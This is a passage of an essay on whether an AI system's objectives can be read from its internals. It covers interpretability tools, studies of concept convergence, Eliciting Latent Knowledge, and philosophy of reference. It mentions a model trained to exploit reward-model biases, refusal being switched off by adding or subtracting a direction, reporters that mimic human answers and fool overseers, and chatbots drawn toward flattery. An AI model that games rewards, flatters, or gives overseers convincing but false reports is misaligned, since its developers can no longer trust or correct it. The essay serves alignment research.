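Their examples support the need for varied situations more clearly than the need for behavioural evidence. A researcher can compare "black" with "mine" without watching the network play, because the two labels disagree on half the turns and the activations fit one better than the other. She could compare "true" with "widely believed by experts" in the same way if she found enough statements on which the experts were wrong. But goals differ from beliefs, because whether a state is a goal depends partly on what it leads the system to do. Patching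 already accounts for this, because its last step is always to check the output.

Behaviour doesn't settle the matter by itself, however. Suppose that a patch makes the mouse go to the wrong side of a corridor.

| What the patch changed | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Goes left | Goes right |
| The mouse always registers cheese on the left | Goes left | Goes left |
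| The mouse now avoids cheese | Goes right | Goes left |
| The mouse registers cheese on the opposite side | Goes right | Goes left |

Testing the mouse with the cheese on each side shows whether the patch makes its map always put the cheese in the same place. The test can't distinguish a reversed goal from a reversed map, because both produce the same moves in every such trial. The cheese-tracking channels might help distinguish them. If they still track the cheese's real position after the patch, the map is probably intact and the patch has changed how the mouse uses it. But this inference assumes that the channels represent the cheese's position, which the researcher believes because they matched it in the mazes she tried.

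## How learned representations differ from human language

Calling some of the mouse's activations "cheese channels" translates a pattern of numbers into English. The translation worked in the mazes that researchers tried. Whether it would work elsewhere depends on how networks store concepts and how closely those concepts match the ones people have words for.

### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. We can treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, and the further the point lies in a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Levine gives the example of refusal. In several public chat models,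 the position along a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off.

Networks seem to represent far more concepts, or features, than they have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. A standard counting argument shows that a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at least 28,000 directions if every pair must be within 6 degrees of a right angle, and for more than 10¹⁷ if the limit is 12 degrees.

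The drawback is interference, which Levine illustrates with five features in two dimensions. The features point toward the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose the features, in order around the pentagon, are cheese, yellow, corner, wall and key. One reads a feature's strength by measuring how far a point lies in that feature's direction. A network can discard negative readings.

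| Features present | Cheese | Yellow | Corner | Wall | Key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Cheese and yellow | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| Cheese and corner | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Yellow at 0.62 of full strength | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When cheese and yellow are both present, each reads 1.31 instead of 1, which does little harm. But cheese and corner together produce exactly the same activations as yellow alone at a lower strength, so nobody could use them to tell the two cases apart.

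Such coincidences should be rarer in real networks, which have many more dimensions. A theorem from signal processing guarantees exact recovery of every feature's strength if few features are active at once and their directions are suitably spread out. If s of m features are active, the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to s log(m/s). But the theorem assumes that the directions are already known, and researchers studying a trained network have to find them.

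Sparse autoencoders, which some teams in the hidden-objective audit used, are designed to infer the directions from the activations. Levine asks whether they find features that the network uses or impose coordinates that merely make the activations easier to describe. Autoencoders may also merge features that usually occur together. If the cheese was always in the corner, an autoencoder might find a single "cheese in the corner" feature even if the network treats the cheese and the corner separately.

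Some features span more than one direction. A network that learns to add numbers on a clock face can store each number as an angle and add the angles. With 12 hours, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The circle takes up two dimensions, and no single direction in it measures how large a number is. In some language models, the representation of a position in a document can be described equally well as a family of separate features or as one continuous curve.

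A network can represent a concept such as cheese more or less strongly, whereas a sentence either contains the word "cheese" or doesn't, and English expresses degrees only roughly, with words such as "slightly". Grammar distinguishes "the cat chased the mouse" from "the mouse chased the cat", but adding up the directions that represent cat, mouse and chasing in a network gives the same point for both sentences, so the network needs another way to represent who did what. People also keep the meanings of their words roughly in common by correcting one another and writing dictionaries. Training doesn't require a network's features to have meanings that people share unless this improves its output.

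### Robins, penguins and birds

A network could still have much the same concepts as people despite storing them differently. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this with three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as furniture or birds. The researchers compared these judgements with the embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) of more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the test requires access to the embeddings.

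An algorithm first sorted each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. The clusters' agreement with those categories averaged about 0.45 for embeddings taken before any processing and about 0.55 at the models' best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60.

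The match was much worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether "robin" was closer than "penguin" to "bird" in each model's embeddings. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. A model might still rank birds sensibly if someone asked it to, so these results don't prove that the models lack information about typicality. Typicality matters for instructions because someone who wants to attract birds to the garden probably has typical birds such as robins in mind.

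Shani and colleagues explain the difference by a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities, and lower totals are better:

- Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. Eight animals in one group give 0 bits, two groups of four give 1 bit, and eight groups of one give 3 bits.
- Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group.

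The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve nuance. But the comparison favours the models. The score includes distortion, which the clustering algorithm is designed to keep small, so its clusters should score well. Human categories such as "furniture" were not chosen to be compact in a model's embedding space. The weak correlations for typicality are better evidence that the concepts differ.

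### Whether different networks converge

If all capable networks ended up with the same concepts, the vocabulary used to express an objective might matter less, because there would be only one to learn. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, whether they learn from text, images or anything else. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) illustrates the hypothesis with the question of whether all AI models represent "cat" in the same way.

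Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They counted how many of those captions belonged to those ten pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text had more matches with the vision models.

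*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways such comparisons can mislead. On some measures, networks with more activations per layer score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Networks with more layers also tend to score higher when only the best match between layers is reported, because there are more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so they no longer matched the pictures, and found the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. If this threshold is 0.4 and the score with the correct captions is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

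Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of overall similarity, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for another. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

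Tests on small collections of pictures may overstate how much vision and language models agree about which pictures are similar. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that when there are only 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two models can then pick the same neighbours because no closer ones are available. In their test with DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLlama, a language model, an average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 by chance. When they searched 15 million pictures instead, the average fell to 0.08. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed far more often, so the larger collection didn't make agreement impossible.

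The agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues looked at the nearest 1% of pictures (150,000 in a collection of 15 million) instead of the nearest ten pictures. The vision model and the language model therefore form similar broad groups, such as cars, but organise the pictures within them differently. For example, the vision model might group cars by camera angle and the language model by make. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so details missing from the captions don't fully explain the gap.

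Researchers still disagree about what the networks share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the metrics Gröger and colleagues compared differ in what they measure as well as in scale. It also measures how closely two models agree on the shortest set of links connecting all the items. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), this agreement rises with model size, though less clearly when the links must also have similar lengths.

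The coarse agreement between networks is encouraging for identifying objectives, but it is limited. It might be possible to translate a goal about cars in general from one network to another, but not a goal about a particular kind of car. The networks in these studies also learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote, so some of the agreement may come from what people choose to photograph and describe. A system trained on very different data might not share it.

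### Words a model is ready to say

Part of a language model's internal processing may already be close to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how a tiny change in a layer's activations at one token would affect the final layer, both at that token and at every later one.
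2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 different texts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for that layer.
3. To interpret an activation vector h, multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

If W is the table of weights that the model uses in this last step, and "norm" rescales its input, the calculation is

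lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging in step 2 separates a general readiness to say "cheese" from an effect that occurs in only one text.

The researchers define the J-space as the set of points reachable by combining a few of these word directions. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities.

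This is good evidence that some of the model's reasoning uses concepts that correspond to English words, but it is weaker evidence about the rest. The lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, so even a completely alien concept would appear as a list of familiar words. It mainly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the J-space.

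The lists also have no grammar, so "reward" and "bias" don't show whether the model's objective is to exploit a bias or avoid one. The researchers partly address this by intervening. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Those concepts therefore affected its behaviour, though this doesn't show that its concept of honesty has the same boundaries as ours.

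### Translation by effect

Another way to translate a message is to match its effects instead of its form. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein tried this with "neuralese", their name for the lists of numbers that cooperating networks learn to send one another. They translated each message into the human phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs.

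Suppose one mouse sends another a signal that leaves the receiver 90% sure that the cheese is on the left. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the belief produced by each English phrase differs from the belief produced by the signal.

| Phrase | Listener's belief that the cheese is on the left | Divergence from the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Left" | 95% | 0.02 |
| "Probably left" | 80% | 0.04 |
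| "Somewhere" | 50% | 0.37 |

"Left" is the best translation, although it makes the listener slightly too confident. The two languages don't have to resemble each other, but the method needs an agreed list of situations for the listener to have beliefs about, here "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right". If the signal also conveyed something not on the list, the translation would leave it out and the divergence wouldn't show the loss.

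In the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts, so each needs ways to refer to the other's. They suggest adding new words when the existing ones don't fit. A useful new word, they say, should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. To demonstrate this, they taught language models one new word that controls the length of answers and another that makes answers more varied.

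*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes how the researchers teach a model a new word. They freeze the model's weights, add a meaningless word such as "~concept", and adjust only that word's embedding until a request for "a ~concept answer" produces answers like those in a set of examples. They then ask the model what the word means. Finally, in what they call plug-in evaluation, they replace the word with the model's definition and check whether the definition has the same effect.

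In an early experiment, researchers taught Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, a new word using examples that were all very short, one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack", which they assumed was a mistake. But when they asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", the model listed three ingredients and told them to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

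This is a single case, and the researchers don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned. But it shows that a definition can be accurate for a model and still mislead people. A model's statement that it aims to give "lack" answers might correctly describe its behaviour in words that no human reader would understand.

The same problem could affect systems that describe activations in full sentences. One natural test is to have a second model reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A good reconstruction would show that the description contains the right information, but the two models might be using a private code, so testers would also need to check that people who read the description can predict what the first model does next.

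### Would an advanced AI's concepts translate into ours?

Current models learn mostly from human text, which may make their concepts unusually familiar. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that AI systems don't think with human concepts and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". John Wentworth, who stated the pointers problem, expects most human concepts to translate into those an AI uses. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he identifies this difference in expectations as the main source of their disagreement about AI.

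Wentworth's position rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds would find the same concepts useful because of how the world is structured. His theorem with Lorell about temperature is one attempt to state when this happens. He thinks that if the hypothesis fails badly, Yudkowsky's pessimism follows, by an argument he admits is oversimplified:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals with superhuman ability.
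2. Those systems will have concepts into which ours can't be translated faithfully, or only at impractical length.
3. We therefore can't give them the goals we intend, because even our instructions will mean something different to them.
4. When a powerful system optimises for the mistranslated goal, the difference will be disastrous.

Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10% to 20% chance of being right about concepts. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth would consider a 99% probability of catastrophe reasonable.

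The fourth step depends on what kind of errors the translation makes. Suppose an AI's concept of honesty agrees closely with ours, except that one answer in 10,000 is a lie that it gives the highest possible score. An AI that picks the best of ten answers will come across such a lie about once in 1,000 attempts. An AI that searches a million answers will come across about 100 of them every time, and will probably choose one. If the errors were all small, even a thorough search would usually find an answer that people consider honest. Approximate agreement is therefore reassuring only if there is some limit on how hard the system optimises or how large the errors can be.

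In a reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky took a more moderate view than in 2022. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects human and AI concepts to agree less on actions, and least on reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", which depend on the mind that uses them. An AI that has nothing like human effort may instead classify problems by which of its methods work on them. He counts human values as reflective concepts. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether current training methods can reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal. Wentworth replied that they don't differ much on this, because he doesn't expect such training to succeed either.

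Other commenters objected that an AI that predicts people well will need to model their values, since values help explain what people do. One answer was that people's choices often don't match the values they claim to have. Another commenter responded that a good predictor would need to represent those claims too, because they also affect behaviour. A capable AI would therefore probably have some concept of human values. But its own goals could be defined in terms of other concepts, just as a historian can understand a Viking's values without sharing them.

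The studies of birds and captions don't settle this disagreement because they mostly concern objects and scenes, where both men expect some match between human and machine concepts. A better test would measure how well the concepts match for "electron", "useful" and "easy to understand" in systems that learned from as little human text as possible. If Yudkowsky's later view is right, the match should get worse in that order.

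### Telling a translator from a mimic

Even if a faithful translation exists, people may be unable to recognise it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that predicts what a camera will show next. The AI may have learned facts about the scene that people watching the video would miss. Its developers therefore want to train a "reporter", which reads the AI's activations and answers questions about the scene in English.

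Two different reporters could do well in training. A direct translator reports what the AI's activations indicate about the scene, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would say and gives that answer. The 2023 blog post *Some Thoughts on Human Abstractions* illustrates the difference with trees.

| What is in front of the camera | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
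| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A real tree | Tree | Tree | Tree |
| A lamp post | Not a tree | Not a tree | Not a tree |
| A perfect papier-mâché tree | Tree | Not a tree | Tree |

If the training data contain only clear cases, the human simulator and the direct translator both score 100%. Adding difficult cases may lead training to favour the human simulator, which repeats human mistakes. If 1% of the examples are fakes that fool the labellers, the human simulator still scores 100%, but the direct translator falls to 99%.

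A model that understands English still has the problem. Predicting what people write requires a concept of what they call a tree, including when they are wrong. A concept of what really is a tree is less useful for this. The post suggests that we might define the real concept as what people would call a tree after studying enough biology, but this process might never settle on one answer, so there may not always be a definite concept to translate into.

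The direct translator might still be simple to specify. The post discusses researcher Collin Burns's argument that it could be picked out by its answers to questions people can't yet settle, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. If each yes-or-no question ruled out half of the candidates, 40 questions could pick one reporter from about a trillion. But nobody knows the right answers, and a short specification doesn't guarantee a small network. Training might produce the human simulator more easily even if the translator takes fewer words to define.

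The post offers some hope that "tree" is a natural concept for the AI too, which might make reporting what the AI believes about trees easier than simulating a person. A commenter suggested that real-world feedback would teach a model which objects are trees. The author replied that a person giving the feedback could still be fooled by a papier-mâché tree.

A reporter that describes the AI's goals would be harder to check than one that describes trees, because developers rarely have reliable labels for goals, a problem that also affects probes. A human simulator would report the goal that the developers would infer from the AI's behaviour, so if they inferred the wrong goal, it would repeat their mistake and they would find its answer convincing.

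### What an English sentence leaves out

Suppose a faithful reporter says that an AI "wants to be honest and helpful". This could describe an AI that gives honesty a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness a weight of 0.4, or one with the weights reversed. Both have to choose between two answers:

| | Honesty | Helpfulness | Score if honesty has weight 0.6 | Score if honesty has weight 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
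| Blunt answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Soothing answer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The same sentence can describe two AIs even though one gives a blunt answer and the other a soothing one. The description could include the weight each AI gives to each value, but "0.6 for honesty" means little to someone who doesn't know how the AI measures honesty. The AI might score a misleading silence at 0.9 or at 0.1, and either score would be consistent with the word "honest".

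A longer report could list examples of what the AI counts as honest. These would help a reader predict its choices in similar cases, but the reader would fill the gaps between them with a human concept of honesty. The more the AI's concept differs from the human one, the more examples the report needs, and it may omit cases that nobody thought to ask about.

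## Whether a representation can be compared with reality

Someone has to check any report about an AI's goals, and the obvious way is to compare the report with the goals themselves. Philosophers have argued since ancient times that nobody can compare a description with the thing it describes. If they are right, the problem affects a report about a mouse as much as one about an advanced AI.

### The comparison objection

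George Berkeley wrote in 1710 that if our ideas are copies of things outside the mind, we see only the copies and can't tell whether any of them resemble the originals. Immanuel Kant presented a similar argument in his logic lectures, and it appears in the handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled for him. In terms of representations, it runs:

1. A representation is accurate if it agrees with its object.
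2. To find out whether it agrees, one has to compare it with the object.
3. One can do this only by representing the object again, for instance by looking at it or measuring it.
4. So one only ever compares representations with other representations.
5. So nobody can find out which representations are accurate.

Suppose a researcher decodes a map from a network. The map shows the cheese in the top right corner of the maze, and she looks at the maze and sees it there. According to the objection, she has only compared the map with her own visual impression, which might also be wrong. The handbook's example is a man in court who calls a witness nobody knows, and the witness tries to establish his own honesty by vouching for the man.

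In *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, Vanzo distinguishes three conclusions that philosophers have drawn. Sextus Empiricus accepted that we can't tell true judgements from false ones. Hilary Putnam concluded that truth can't consist in agreement with reality. Berkeley concluded that the objects we know don't exist independently of minds.

Vanzo argues that Kant's answer was closer to Berkeley's. On this reading, Kant thinks we can trust a judgement about an event if it rests on the senses, concerns the kind of object people can experience, and fits with other such judgements through cause and effect. These checks are enough because the mind helps to shape the objects of experience. The comparison is then possible, but the objects compared are no longer independent of human ways of thinking.

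### Does it follow that no representation is better than another?

Step 4 supports the modest claim that no check is free of concepts. Anyone who looks into the maze has to recognise the cheese as cheese. Even step 5 doesn't imply the much stronger claim that no representation is more accurate than another, because one map could be more accurate without anyone knowing it.

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 either, because agreement between representations can be evidence even if we don't already trust one of them. Suppose the cheese is in one of 16 cells, and a camera and a set of scales under the floor each report which one. Nobody knows whether either instrument works. If their reports are random and unrelated, they will agree in one trial in 16, or about 6% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong cell at random, they will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/15,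 or about 64%, of trials. A long run of trials with 64% agreement is therefore good evidence that both instruments are responding to the same thing.

Agreement between the camera and the scales doesn't show what they are measuring, since a heavy yellow brick might have the same effect on both. It also counts for little if one report influenced the other. According to Vanzo, Kant had reason to distrust mere coherence, because he thought Christian Wolff's philosophy was a model of systematic order but full of false principles and bad proofs. The instruments' agreement differs from this kind of coherence because the camera can't adjust its reports to fit the scales, as a philosopher can adjust his judgements to fit together.

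Maps can also fail in ways their makers don't control. Suppose one map shows a gap where another shows a wall, and a researcher sends the mouse to that spot. She needs the concept of a wall to describe what happens, but the concept doesn't determine whether the mouse gets through. A map that leads to fewer failures of this kind is more accurate about walls.

The strong claim also undermines itself, because if no representation is more accurate than another, the five-step account of how people check representations is no more accurate than its denial.

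The modest claim is still true, and in practice it means that a check can miss the difference between any two objectives that the checker's concepts don't distinguish, such as wanting cheese and wanting something yellow.

### Quine's rabbits

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a different problem in *Word and Object* (1960), which Chalmers describes as a forerunner of Davidson's work on interpretation. A linguist meets speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She translates it as "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Wherever one of the three is present, so are the others, and anyone who points at one also points at the others.

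She might point at the ears, then the feet, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speakers say yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole rabbit, because ears and feet are different parts. But she also has to translate their word for "same". If it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a yes fits "rabbit part" equally well. Quine concluded that different translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

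Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that the way speakers combine words narrows the options. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", then "white gavagai" should apply to a brown rabbit with a white tail, because the tail is a white rabbit part. If the speakers refuse to say it, the linguist has to translate "white" as something like "part of a white animal" for rabbits but as plain "white" for milk. The "rabbit part" translation gets more complicated with each such adjustment, which is a good reason to prefer "rabbit". Quine could still ask why the simpler translation must be the true one.

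An observer of the mouse can ignore the parallel question of whether it wants to reach a piece of cheese or an undetached part of one. No maze could distinguish the two goals, because a mouse that reaches one also reaches the other.

### Relabelling a grid

Rabbits and rabbit parts are in the same place, but Putnam proved in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that words can be reinterpreted to refer to completely different things without changing which sentences are true. A grid of four cells shows how this works. The new interpretation below swaps the two cells on the right.

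| Label | Usual reference | New reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Top left | Top left |
| B | Top right | Bottom right |
| C | Bottom left | Bottom left |
| D | Bottom right | Top right |

The meanings of the other words have to change to match. "Next to" usually means that two cells share a side, but now it means that they are in different rows. "Has cheese" keeps its usual meaning for cells on the left, but for a cell on the right it now means that the *other* cell on the right has cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the top right.

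| Sentence | Usual meaning | New meaning | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "B has cheese" | The top right contains cheese | The cell above the bottom right contains cheese | Yes, on both |
| "D has cheese" | The bottom right contains cheese | The cell below the top right contains cheese | No, on both |
| "A is next to B" | The top left and top right share a side | The top left and bottom right are in different rows | Yes, on both |
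| "A is next to D" | The top left and bottom right share a side | The top left and top right are in different rows | No, on both |

The same is true of every other sentence about the grid, wherever the cheese is. Let π be the rule that swaps the two cells. A label that referred to cell x now refers to π(x), and a word that was true of x is now true of π(x). So "B has cheese" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one. Sentences containing words such as "not", "and" and "every" also keep their truth values, because π pairs each cell with exactly one cell.

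Four cells allow 24 interpretations of this kind, including the usual one. Eight of them, the rotations and reflections of the grid, also leave the meaning of "next to" unchanged. These eight are a problem for structural theories of representation, which hold that internal states represent the world by having the same pattern of relations as the things they stand for. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, examples of direction words applied to a grid. From examples of north and east, it could work out south and west. It could also do this when the researchers rotated the grid so that the words no longer had their ordinary meanings. GPT-3's structure of directions therefore fitted both the real compass and a rotated one, and the examples connected it to one or the other. Goldstein and Levinstein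 accept that shared structure alone doesn't settle what a state refers to.

The mouse's goal is more settled, though. Suppose its goal is for one cell to contain both the mouse and the cheese. If we reinterpret "has the mouse" in the same way as "has cheese", one cell "has the mouse" and "has cheese" exactly when the real mouse has reached the real cheese. The parts of the goal are now about different cells, but the same outcomes satisfy the whole. If an objective depends only on which outcomes would satisfy it, relabelling has changed only the notation.

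Mixing the two interpretations causes harm. If an engineer copies the instruction "go to B" into a system that uses the new labels, the mouse will go to the bottom right. The same problem applies to the reward functions of the maximising and minimising mice, since each was safe only with its own planner.

Putnam also considered a more radical possibility, that an interpretation is acceptable as long as it makes the agent's theory true. Suppose a network's map wrongly puts the cheese in cell C. If we decide that "C" refers to the top right and "B" to the bottom left, and change nothing else, the map is correct about the cheese. If every such reinterpretation were allowed, an agent could hardly ever be wrong, so we could rarely explain its failures by false beliefs. Something has to rule out most of these interpretations, and philosophers have proposed causes, functions and natural properties.

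### What causes the state

A sensor could establish which cell each label refers to. Suppose a lamp marked "B has cheese" lights up only when there is cheese in the top right cell. If "has cheese" has its usual meaning, "B" must refer to the top right, and moving the cheese through the other cells establishes what the other labels refer to. The mouse's actions help in the same way if it heads for the top right whenever that lamp is on.

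Language models without cameras have only indirect links to the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein think that such a link may be enough for representation. They point out that a barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both.

The main objection is that every state has many causes. Cheese reflects yellow light, the light produces pixel values, and the pixel values produce activations, so it is unclear why the mouse's cheese channel should represent the cheese and not the light. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Jerry Fodor's answer, which uses zebras as an example. A mule painted to look like a zebra can make someone think "zebra", but only because real zebras produce the same thought. Zebras would still produce it if painted mules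 didn't, so the thought is about zebras.

For the mouse, Fodor's test may give the unwelcome answer that the channel represents pixel values and nothing in the maze. Suppose the channel responds to yellow patches. Cheese then activates it only because cheese looks yellow, and other yellow patches would activate it even if all cheese were blue, so the channel seems to represent yellow. But yellow patches activate it only by producing certain pixel values, which would have the same effect if a camera fault had produced them. By the same reasoning, the channel represents the pixel values rather than yellow.

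In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) look to a system's training for the causal link that gives its output meaning. They adapt Saul Kripke's account of names, on which "Paris" refers to Paris because a chain of speakers leads back to the city. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that assesses loan applicants. They suggest that its output means "high risk" because the training process scored it against cases that people had labelled "high risk".

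The details of training then affect the meaning. Suppose the person labelling the cases marks three safe borrowers as high risk by mistake. The output means "high risk or one of these three people" if it stands for whatever the cases labelled high risk have in common, but "high risk" if it stands for what the labeller had in mind. Using the labeller's intention seems natural here, but the same rule would work poorly for goals. The agent that ran past the coin would count as pursuing the coin because its trainers intended it to, and nobody could discover that a system had learned the wrong goal.

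The scoring rule may also matter. Suppose SmartCredit gives a probability of 0.01 that a borrower is high risk, and the borrower does turn out to be. Under the Brier score, as Cappelen and Dever calculate it, the penalty is 1.960, and it would rise to only 1.996 if the probability were 0.001. Under log loss, another common rule, the penalty would rise from 2 to 3. Training with log loss therefore pushes a network much harder to avoid extreme errors.

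Cappelen and Dever imagine that the credit-scoring network SmartCredit wrongly labels some people high risk, and that most of them speculate in bitcoin. Its output might mean "high risk" under one theory of content and "bitcoin speculator or high risk" under another. They propose choosing the theory that gives the system's users the most knowledge, and that choice depends partly on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators. If the bank changed its lending policy, the meaning of the output could change while the network stayed the same. This might be acceptable for a credit score, which exists to inform the bank. It is harder to accept for an objective, because the system's objective would then depend on the interests of whoever is interpreting it.

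### What the state is for

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. In animals, natural selection provides the function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can do the same for networks, because it keeps the weights that reduce error, much as selection keeps useful traits. Unlike genetic mutation, training doesn't change weights at random, but they see no reason why this should matter. These theories have the advantage of allowing for misrepresentation. A heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, and a network channel with the function of tracking cheese misrepresents a gem as cheese if it responds to one.

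The main objection is that selection can't distinguish between features that always occurred together, so it can't settle whether the frog is after flies or small black dots. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving things because such things reliably produce those states. A philosopher who thinks the states represent food can accept the same history of selection. The coin agent's training doesn't settle what its objective is either.

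Functions also depend on history, which can seem irrelevant. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. As Cappelen and Dever note, Swampman has no evolutionary history, so his states seem to have no functions and therefore no content. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of the trained maze-solving mouse, the new mouse would make the same moves, but on this theory it would represent nothing and so have no represented objective.

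Cappelen and Dever also list several possible sources of an AI's purpose: what its designers intended, what helps the system survive, or what people and the AI are trying to do together. These can conflict. For example, a chatbot's designers might want it to give accurate answers, while flattering answers keep it popular and therefore in use.

### Which properties are natural

Lewis's preference for natural properties, his answer to Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), gives another reason to reject the relabelled grid. On the new interpretation, "has cheese" is true of a cell on the left that contains cheese and of a cell on the right that doesn't, if the other cell on the right does. These cells have little in common. The preference has to apply to the interpretation as a whole, because "in a different row from", the new meaning of "next to", is natural by itself.

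The main objection is that the proposal needs an account of what makes a property natural. Lewis thought that physics was discovering the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are more natural the more simply one can define them in those terms. A definition of cheese in terms of mass and charge would be enormous, and a definition of honesty would probably be longer still. Nobody can write out such definitions, so it's hard to use them to choose between two slightly different concepts of honesty. The proposal does specify a language for measuring simplicity, but a sceptic about natural properties will ask why that language is the right one.

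A further problem is that networks may have learned irregular categories. Suppose a mouse goes to yellow objects of any size and to orange objects only if they are large. Someone who prefers natural properties might say that it wants yellow things, and would be surprised when it ran to a large orange box. Lewis could reply that an interpretation must also fit the mouse's behaviour, and that fit matters more here. Naturalness would then mainly help to choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

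### "Just more theory"

Putnam replied that all of these proposals are "just more theory". For example, the claim that "cheese" refers to cheese because cheese causes people to use the word is itself made of words. We can reinterpret "causes" and "refers" along with the rest, so that the claim stays true while "cheese" refers to something else. We can reinterpret "function" and "natural" in the same way.

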